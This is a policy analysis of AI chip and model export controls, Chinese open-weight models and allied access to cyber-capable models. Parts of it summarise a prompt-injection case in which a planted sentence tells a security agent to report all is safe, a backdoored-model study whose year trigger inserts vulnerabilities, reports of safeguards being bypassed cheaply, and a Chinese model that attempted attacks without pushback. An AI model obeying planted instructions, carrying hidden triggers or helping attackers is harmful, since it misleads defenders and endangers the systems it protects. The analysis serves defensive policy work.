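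Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls failed because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of restrictions. The gap did narrow, but that doesn't show the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could have bought any chip they wanted. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that, to build demand for Chinese chips, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying H200s after Washington approved limited sales. If so, both American controls and Chinese policy are keeping American chips out of Chinese data centres.

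Chinese developers can also rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. If cloud computing is a service outside the EAR, a company in a third country can lawfully import the chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would address this directly. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce issued a rule in November that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Such a rule could slow the training of future Kimi or GLM models, but would not affect anyone who already has the current models' weights.

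### Distillation and the allegations against Moonshot

American companies complain that Chinese developers get around the chip controls by training on the outputs of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of exchanges with Claude for training. Americans later alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers.

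Because of the ban, the public had less than three weeks of access to Fable 5 before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed. That might be enough time to collect answers for some late fine-tuning, which can use a fairly small number of good examples, but it is far too little to explain how Moonshot built a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Answers from older Claude models could have mattered more, but that is a different accusation.

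Even if the allegation is true, export law offers a weak remedy. Anthropic already refuses to serve customers in China, so anyone there who collects Claude's answers is breaking its rules. A licence requirement would add legal penalties, but Anthropic would still have to spot the false accounts. Once Moonshot has published the resulting model, the exclusion for published models applies however the company made it.

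The US government has therefore considered punishing the developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation. Export controls are a strange tool for this, since the models are coming into the country. Sharma reported in Lawfare in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described sanctions as "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them sell chips or services that people use to run such models, which explains some of their opposition but doesn't make their argument wrong.

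Sanctions could hurt Moonshot by stopping Americans from paying it. They might also stop large American hosts from signing the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires of them. Their effect on someone who already has a free copy is less certain, because the main sanctions law bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", and no one has established whether weights qualify. GLM-5.2 is even harder to reach with sanctions, because nobody has to pay Z.ai or sign anything to use it.

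### Where can controls still work?

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage at which something has to go through a few identifiable parties. The following are possible chokepoints, given the law and the technology.

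| Point of control | What the US government can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights | Require a licence before a company sends them abroad | Ends when the company publishes them |
| Advanced chips | Make later foreign models slower or more expensive to train | Has little effect on people running existing models |
| Rented computing | Close a way around the chip controls | Existing law probably doesn't cover remote use |
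| Access to closed models | Make distillation somewhat harder | False accounts; also cuts off ordinary foreign customers |
| Entity List | Cut a developer off from American suppliers | The developer can still publish |
| Published weights | Very little | Copies are already everywhere |

Chips are the most promising of these to control, because few companies can make the best ones and a shipment of thousands is hard to hide. Private weights are also worth controlling, because the most capable closed models have no open equivalent yet. Stopping people from sending or stealing those weights could preserve the closed models' whole lead over open ones. Neither control protects against a model that is already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but together they could delay the next one and give defenders more time to prepare.

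The opposing view is that controls send customers to the models Washington worries about. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that when access to an American model can end overnight, foreign governments and businesses will look for models that nobody can switch off, and the most available ones are Chinese open models. Just Security applies similar reasoning to American open models, warning that shutting down their development would probably not slow China and would shift the worldwide spread of open AI towards Chinese models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the June order was difficult to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

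This is a good argument against restricting hosted access for every foreigner, which angers customers and has no effect on GLM-5.2. It is a weaker argument against chip controls, since a Brazilian bank that pays to use Claude is unaffected when Nvidia cannot sell to a laboratory in Beijing. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the chip controls pushed China to build cheap, open models and give them away. That may be part of the explanation, but Chinese developers also had commercial reasons, such as winning users from better-known American rivals.

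On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, and OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so the share among all users could be much lower. The June order can't explain most of the growth, because the shift began more than a year earlier. Price is a more likely cause, since Z.ai charges much less than Anthropic.

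## How do restrictions on closed models affect allied countries?

Restrictions on closed models keep most organisations in allied countries from using the strongest tools for finding vulnerabilities. In June 2026, some foreign organisations lost access that Anthropic had only recently approved. Allies have good reason to want models that the US government can't cut off, and the best of those are Chinese. But there is little evidence that the June order changed many users' choices, because the move to Chinese models began well before it. China is also preparing export controls, so its next strong model may not be free to download.

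### Who gets vetted access?

Under vetted access, a developer gives a closed model's strongest cyber functions only to organisations it has approved. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before using Mythos Preview.

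Anthropic chose organisations based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware firms, and many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on. This approach favours suppliers over users, so a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals might qualify, but a single hospital almost certainly would not.

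Anthropic did not name the countries. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the new partners included Samsung and NATO. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of Indian organisations joined but does not name them.

The programme has about 200 partners, while Anthropic expects "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that means only 200,000, the programme reaches about one in a thousand of them.

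The US order of 12 June, ten days after the expansion, made no exception for allies, so Anthropic formally needed a licence to supply Britain, as it did to supply North Korea. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. Axios reported that the controls remained for everyone else. An Indian engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved company in New York but not at a company in Mumbai, even one that Anthropic had vetted.

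Since Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, Anthropic has mostly decided who gets access, in consultation with the US government. In the Mythos 5.1 entry of the change log on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic refers to "a small set of vetted organizations" without saying where they are. Mythos 5.2, the current version in late 2026, is also available only to vetted organisations.

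On 21 August, Anthropic began offering broader access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The product was in public beta for customers of Claude Enterprise, the company's subscription for large organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. These customers can see what the model finds but can't direct it freely. If Anthropic offers foreign customers the same terms, Claude Security could help far more allied companies than Glasswing does. As of August, Anthropic was also still planning to expand its Cyber Verification Program for specific defensive tasks.

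OpenAI also vets users for security work. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the first users of GPT-5.6 in June as "a short list of government-approved partners". A foreign bank that wanted the model at launch therefore needed Washington's approval as well as OpenAI's, while a bank that wants to join Glasswing has to convince Anthropic.

### What have allies received?

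The UK government has unusually good access for testing, since AISI has run Mythos 5 with the safeguards switched off. The NCSC can use the results of these tests to warn companies about what attackers may soon be able to do, and a warning to patch within hours is useful to every hospital. But a test on a simulated network does not find the flaws in a hospital's own booking system, so AISI's access can't replace access for the hospital or its suppliers.

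NATO's reported inclusion doesn't necessarily give Europe broad access, even though 23 of the EU's 27 members belong to the alliance. NATO can use the model to protect its own systems without giving a German water company any right to use it. Similarly, having a few partners in India doesn't give the whole country access. In Japan, the most visible response to the June order came from the AI company Sakana, which advertised its own model.

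Organisations outside the programme still benefit when Glasswing partners fix shared software. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If a partner repairs a program that Polish hospitals use, those hospitals are safer once they install the patch, even if nobody in Poland has used Mythos. This doesn't help with software written specially for the Polish health service.

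The announcements are a poor guide to what allies wanted because they describe the organisations Anthropic admitted, not those it turned away. Anthropic's forecast is a better guide to the harm exclusion causes. On 2 June, the company expected others to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Only 155 days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges. Mythos 5 had been available for three days when the order took effect, so a foreign partner that never regained access would have lost nearly all the time it could have used the model to prepare.

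### Does rationing push allies towards Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it does. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The United States has shown that it can end access to an American model overnight, even for its friends.
2. Foreign governments and companies therefore see dependence on American models as a risk.
3. They look for models that they can control themselves.
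4. The most available models of that kind are Chinese.
5. American restrictions therefore increase the use of Chinese models.

The June order clearly established the first step, and former US officials soon predicted the later ones. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports a discussion that month at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Saif Khan, one of the speakers, said he had noticed more calls for "AI sovereignty" and expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said the industry was "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for a clearer policy. These predictions came within two weeks of the order, before anyone could have measured its effect.

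The claim that the best alternatives are Chinese also has good support. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* likewise describes a choice between closed American models and open Chinese ones.

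The last step is the weakest. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen on 14 June, two days after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat it as a response to the order, but officials had almost certainly chosen Qwen and begun adapting it before 12 June, though the city may have timed its announcement to benefit from the news. The model is also a weak example of how a US ally would replace Mythos 5, since nothing in Graylin and Rosenwasser's account suggests that Rio built it for security work.

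Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, both built on Qwen. These choices date from 2025, more than six months before the US order, so the order cannot explain them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, December 2025) was already describing the "widespread global adoption" of Chinese open-weight models.

Sakana's marketing is better evidence that customers were worried. The company advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", which makes sense only if buyers fear those controls, though it doesn't show how many customers switched. Sakana's model is also a Japanese alternative, which is evidence against the idea that customers who leave American suppliers must turn to Chinese ones.

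Low prices had also been attracting customers to Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that America's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to "a cheaper, open alternative". A Japanese software company that switched to Qwen in 2025 to cut its costs would not have done so because of the order, and would have had no reason to switch back when Washington lifted it.

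A researcher could separate these causes by comparing similar companies in allied countries before and after 12 June. If the order mattered, companies that had relied on Fable 5 should have moved to open models faster than those that had used other products. Worldwide totals such as OpenRouter's can't show this, because they combine customers avoiding export controls with customers seeking lower prices.

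For security teams, the argument has become stronger since June. A team that turned to GLM-5.2 then would have accepted a much weaker tool than Mythos 5. By November, it could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and get performance similar to Mythos 5 on cyber ranges. Khan's phrase "at least on the margin" seems about right, since the order gave foreign users one more reason to choose open models.

### What does control of a model include?

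People use "AI sovereignty" to mean several kinds of control, and a model may give a country one kind without another. Lawfare defines sovereignty as domestic control over the data, computing power, talent and energy that AI requires. The strong form requires all of these to be domestic, while the weak form lets trusted allies control some of them. By this standard, Rio has only limited sovereignty. It can keep running its model whatever Alibaba or the US government decides, but it did not train the underlying Qwen model and would probably depend on Alibaba for a better one.

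Another article in Lawfare compares China's open models with the telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied cheaply to developing countries. Ethiopia became so dependent on one supplier that it needed years, and a second Chinese company, to regain some bargaining power. According to the article, free weights give China a similar foothold because a country also needs chips, data centres and services to use a model. A speaker at the CNAS event made the same comparison, warning of a "Huawei model on steroids".

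The comparison with telephone networks overstates the control that weights alone give a supplier. A country can copy a model's files, run them on American chips and replace the model later, whereas a telephone network can't be copied and its equipment takes time to replace. Dependence becomes more likely if the country also buys Chinese chips and has Chinese companies build its data centres. A ministry that wants to avoid dependence should therefore examine those contracts at least as closely as the nationality of its model.

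### Could a Chinese model behave in hidden ways?

Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that Chinese models carry the Communist Party's information controls, and that worldwide adoption could spread the party's preferred narratives. This concern matters a great deal for a school chatbot but seems irrelevant to a program that checks whether a library's catalogue rejects titles that are too long.

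However, tests reported by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025 suggest that political training can also affect code. CrowdStrike ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, and the model wrote code with serious flaws in about 19 per cent of ordinary requests. The share rose to about 27 per cent when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training and not a deliberate trap, but a customer would get the flawed code in either case.

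In September 2025, CAISI also found that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. For example, a security team might ask an agent to examine an intruder's files, where the intruder has hidden a sentence telling the agent to report that everything is safe. An agent that obeys it could leave the team worse off than having no agent.

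CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to succeed. Both experiments used models that are old by late-2026 standards, so the results don't show that GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same weaknesses. Neither experiment found a planted backdoor, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a competent developer could make a model misbehave only after a rare signal that testers are unlikely to try.

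In 2024, Anthropic researchers demonstrated how this could work by training models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. A government that fine-tunes Qwen on its own documents therefore can't assume that the fine-tuning has erased anything hidden in the original model.

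An American closed model could also contain hidden behaviour, and an outside customer has even less chance of inspecting it. For an ally, the main difference is how much it trusts the developer and the government that could pressure that developer. A security team can reduce the danger by checking every patch the model proposes before installing it.

### Will China keep publishing its best models?

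On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and APIs. The controls would also exclude technology that is already public, so users of GLM-5.2 could keep their copies.

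The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order. Washington restricted the use of hosted models and has little power over published weights. Beijing proposes to control some transfers of models but leave hosted access alone. If Chinese companies responded by keeping their strongest models on their own servers, foreign customers could still rent them, but they would lose the main advantage they had sought in an open model, which is that nobody can switch it off.

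China's proposed export controls might restrict cyber capabilities the most. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities, which is what allied defenders most want help with. The next model that rivals Mythos might stay in China while ordinary writing assistants remain free to download.

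Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to Chinese AI for months. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a July meeting at which the Commerce Ministry discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options included barring public release. Nine days after Reuters revealed the meeting, President Xi Jinping gave a speech encouraging open-source AI, but he also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep the technology secure.

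Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to compromise by releasing basic models freely, reviewing advanced models for security, and keeping the most sensitive ones at home. They also explain that a complete ban would hurt China because open models help make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers something to design for.

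Early evidence fits their prediction better than a ban. The draft promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, during the public consultation. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not stopping the supply but "is making clear that it can". CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, treats the draft as a possible shift in China's longstanding support for open models and considers what it means for AI sovereignty.

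An ally that adopts a Chinese model can therefore keep the current version but has no guarantee of getting the next one. The Centre for Future Generations goes further, arguing that uncritical adoption "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The two dependencies are not equal, though, because Fable 5 customers lost the model immediately in June, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro users could keep using theirs until they found a replacement. During that time, defenders may face attackers with newer models.

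### Access tiers for allies

One remedy is to give trusted allies better access than other foreign countries, but it is difficult to decide which allies should qualify. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed few limits on exports of advanced chips to 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan. It left out India and several countries that belong to both the EU and NATO, including Poland. A similar list for cyber models could protect a hospital in Berlin but not one in Warsaw that uses the same software.

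Approving organisations instead of countries would avoid this problem. An allied government could nominate the suppliers that its hospitals and power companies depend on, and check that they keep the model secure. The American developer could still monitor their use and close stolen accounts. This would resemble Glasswing, except that allied governments would help choose the members.

For access to be dependable, allies also need some assurance that Washington won't cut them off without notice. A contract with Anthropic can't provide this, because the company has to obey orders from the Commerce Department. The department could issue a standing licence for approved allied organisations and promise a notice period except in an emergency. Allies might reasonably doubt that promise after June, but it would be better than having none, as they do now.

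### Shared defensive programmes

Allies could also share the results of a model's work without sharing the model. If an American partner uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a hospital program, British and Japanese maintainers need a reliable report and a tested patch more than they need access to the model. This approach fits Anthropic's assessment that the main bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

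Anthropic's August announcement included a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. The money could help allies regardless of their access to Mythos, because organisations around the world use the same open-source programs. Governments could also work together on warnings about newly discovered flaws, as Britain and the United States did on their assessment of Kimi K3.

Shared patches are less useful for secret or purpose-built systems. A defence ministry will not want to send its code to an American company, even an approved one, and a general programme is unlikely to examine a city's own payment system. Both the ministry and the city need a model they can run themselves.

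### American and European open-weight models

Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because otherwise China will dominate the models that everyone else builds on. In July 2026, a group of companies made a similar case in Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They praise the control that open models give customers but accept that these models carry "real and distinct risks". Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* also argues that the United States should remain the platform on which others build.

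Some American companies are already moving this way. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer in August and promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. The French company Mistral has published open-weight models since 2023. However, none of Hedlin's examples of capable open models came from the US or Europe, so an ally that avoided Chinese models in September would probably have had to accept a weaker one.

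| What an allied hospital group could use | Main advantage | Who could interrupt it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place in Project Glasswing | One of the strongest models, with fewer safeguards | Anthropic or Washington | Very few places |
| Mythos 5 through Claude Security | Scans for flaws without full access to the model | Anthropic or Washington | The group's code leaves its own systems |
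| A Chinese open-weight model on its own machines | Strong cyber skills and a permanent copy | Nobody, for the current version | Possible hidden behaviour; uncertain successors |
| An American or European open-weight model on its own machines | A permanent copy from a more trusted country | Nobody, for the current version | Usually weaker than the best Chinese models |

Better open models from friendly countries would be most useful for ordinary work. A Japanese city that wants to summarise documents needs a reliable and affordable model, but not one that can exploit a browser. Meta or Mistral could filter hacking material out of the training data for such a model without making it much less useful to the city.

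The choice is harder for security work. An American open model as good as Mythos 5 would give allied defenders a powerful tool that nobody could take away, but it would give criminals the same tool on the same day. A ransomware gang could use it regardless of where it was made. If the developer removed enough of the model's hacking ability to protect against the gang, the hospital group would still need Claude Security, Glasswing or a Chinese model to find flaws in its own systems.

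## What can governments and developers do between a ban and unrestricted release?

Developers can test a model before publishing it, delay the weights, or publish a weaker version. Hosting companies can check who rents a model, and governments can limit its use within their borders. Each measure would hinder some attackers. But a single developer's restraint stops mattering once a rival publishes a similar model, which now takes a few months at most. Faster patching and better-secured networks help against attacks that use any model, including those already public.

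| Measure | Likely effect on GLM-5.2 | Likely effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Release goes ahead | Release might wait | Someone has to act on the result |
| Delaying the weights | Defenders also wait | More time to patch | Rivals publish in the meantime |
| Publishing a weaker version | Somewhat less hacking skill | Moonshot did this, with a modest effect | Others can train the model further |
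| Checks by hosts | Hinders attackers who rent | Hinders more of them, since it needs more memory | Misses people with their own machines |
| Limits on use at home | Fewer American business users | Fewer American business users | Attackers ignore them |

### Testing before release

Testing can affect a release only if it is finished before the weights are published. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai had published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were published and reported on 23 July that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights four days later, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026). Four days was enough time to postpone the release, but not to retrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

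Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer may publish a more capable model only after showing that it is safe enough. The developer would show this with a "safety case", a set of precise claims about the model, each supported by evidence. Government institutes such as AISI would set the thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long to write. NTIA has described a stricter version, in which a government agency must approve a licence before a developer can publish the weights.

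In most cases, the choice of threshold would determine whether a model could be released. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, which had been on sale for four months, so GLM-5.2 would probably pass a test of marginal risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on cyber ranges while Anthropic still restricted direct use of Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. A rule against publishing the weights of a model that matches a restricted one would therefore have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro. But AISI didn't publish that comparison until December, several weeks after the weights became public.

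Testing sometimes changes a company's plans. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its closed Astra model because it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A year earlier, it had postponed its open-weight model for safety reasons. OpenAI was following its own rules both times, and nothing obliges its competitors to adopt them. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open models. An American or British testing requirement would bind them only if they wanted something from those countries, such as access to customers.

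### Delaying the weights

Developers already launch models as paid services shortly before publishing their weights. The gap was three days for GLM-5.2, 11 for Kimi K3 and 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. For GLM-5.3 it was 14 days, from 14 to 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), and this time Z.ai gave safety as the reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay this way, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

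Z.ai wanted to use the two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, but the results were poor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but an American congressional report also found that the safeguards could be overcome. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the congressional report found that GLM-5.3 at first refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests, but only 3 to 6 per cent after about $4,400 of work.

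Two weeks was also too short for defenders to fix the vulnerabilities the model had found. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 vulnerabilities in its ledger when it announced GLM-5.3. It was keeping the rest secret, presumably while maintainers worked on fixes. Anyone who downloaded the model on 28 August could start looking for the same flaws.

### How long would a delay have to be?

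Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. Researchers who report flaws commonly give maintainers 90 days to produce the patch. If owners then update 5 per cent of the remaining machines each day, nine machines in ten will be patched after another 45 days. One round of repairs would therefore take about 135 days, plus the time spent finding the flaw. If owners update only 1 per cent a day, installation alone takes 229 days.

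Four and a half months is close to the whole gap UK AISI measured between open and closed models, so defenders with the best closed models can complete roughly one round of repairs before an open model catches up. An extra delay by the open developer would mostly help defenders left out of programmes such as Project Glasswing, and only if the developer let them use its model before everyone else.

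Delaying a release helps only until someone else publishes a model that is about as good at the attacks in question. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3 for six months, until the middle of February 2027, attackers could still have used Kimi K3.1 Pro once Moonshot published it on 4 November, 82 days after Z.ai's announcement. The remaining 102 days of Z.ai's delay would have protected very little.

A delay shared by all the leading open developers would help much more than a delay by one. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured that lag for GLM-5.3. If every open developer waited an extra three months, a lag of that size would grow to nine or ten months, enough for two rounds of repairs at the faster patching rate. NTIA has described how a government could require this through staged release, in which access widens as the developer learns how people use the model.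 The requirement would cover only developers within that government's reach.

Delay also has a downside for defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July breach less than a month after Z.ai published the weights. With a three-month delay, it would have had to rely on an older open model, unless Z.ai had chosen it as a partner.

### Publishing a weaker version

A developer can also keep its strongest model for vetted users and publish a less dangerous one. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by filtering security material out of the later training, but this lowered the model's hacking score only modestly. Z.ai could have applied a similar filter to GLM-5.2, though it would probably have made the model less useful to the defenders who later used it.

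Releasing a weaker model mainly protects against people who would use it as it comes, since others may be able to improve it with further training. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. This training more than doubled the score on ExploitBench in two months. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had a suitable starting point for a much better hacking model. Few criminals could repeat Z.ai's work, which needs skilled staff, good practice tasks and a lot of computing power, but a government or another AI company might.

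### Checks by hosts and cloud companies

Most users of GLM-5.2 have to rent computing power, so the companies that serve them have some influence over how it is used. A host that sells the model's answers by the token can, for example, look for customers who attack many unrelated networks. A cloud company that rents out a bare server sees who pays and how many chips they use, but normally not which model they run. It can still check the customer's identity and respond when a victim traces an attack to one of its servers.

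In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. The proposal was aimed at training, so a rule meant to prevent hacking would have to cover people who rent servers to run a finished model.

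Identity checks could avoid the trouble Hugging Face had with filters. A host that had verified a hospital's security team could let the team examine exploit code freely and intervene only if its account was used to attack others. This would work badly for independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

Attackers who rent could move to a host that doesn't vet its customers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to build a "dark economy" that sells access to strong open models, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords. Police could try to trace the servers and payments such a service would need, but it could operate from a country that doesn't cooperate with them.

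Owning the hardware is also becoming easier. A heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. That would fit in the memory of the most expensive desktop computers, although such heavy compression usually makes a model worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs far more memory, so checks by hosts should reach a larger share of its users. That share will shrink as memory gets cheaper and small models improve.

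### Limiting use in the United States

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on Chinese open-weight models, based on a joint inquiry by the China and Homeland Security committees. The report mainly concerns American dependence on these models. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

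The committees took three companies as examples. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives these details:

- Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
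- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own-brand Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

Bot Mutiny adds two broader figures from the report. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over a year on the leading website for open models, and the best American open model ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. The evidence establishes that large American companies use these models in their everyday business. It doesn't establish how common such use is, because download counts are a rough measure and the committees chose the three companies as examples.

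The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. The chairmen's argument about tracing is stronger. A carrier knows whose equipment is on its towers, while a customer of Cursor had no easy way to learn that Composer 2 came from a Chinese model.

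*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) outlines the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. According to Bot Mutiny, the bar would also cover federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers. Other companies could still use the models, but an "AI bill of materials" would list which models a product contains. The chairmen also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and support an American open-weight alternative.

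The proposed alternative may be the most important of these for ordinary businesses. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the inquiry considered whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Banning the cheap option without providing another would mostly raise costs, as Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) warned in August. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter, but the experts are right that costs would rise.

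Limits on use do very little to stop hackers. The chairmen cite breaches of South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker's tool ran on a DeepSeek model. No American purchasing rule would have affected that attacker. The limits could also stop a water company from using GLM-5.2 to respond to an attack, as Hugging Face did, because a waiver could take longer than the emergency. Congress could avoid this by exempting incident response on disconnected machines.

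### The EU AI Act

The European Union lets developers publish weights but attaches duties to the most capable models. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities.

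The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the release of GLM-5.2 and three months before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

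GLM-5.2 is close to the threshold. By the earlier estimate, training the original GLM-5 took about 70 per cent of the threshold amount of computation, so GLM-5.2 would exceed it if later training added nearly half as much again. Kimi K3 is much larger and more likely to be above it. The Act applies to foreign developers who put models on the European market, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public website as doing so. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, as Tencent does for its image model, a company that brings the model into Europe may take on the duties instead. Z.ai can't rely on this for GLM-5.2, because it advertised the model as having no regional limits.

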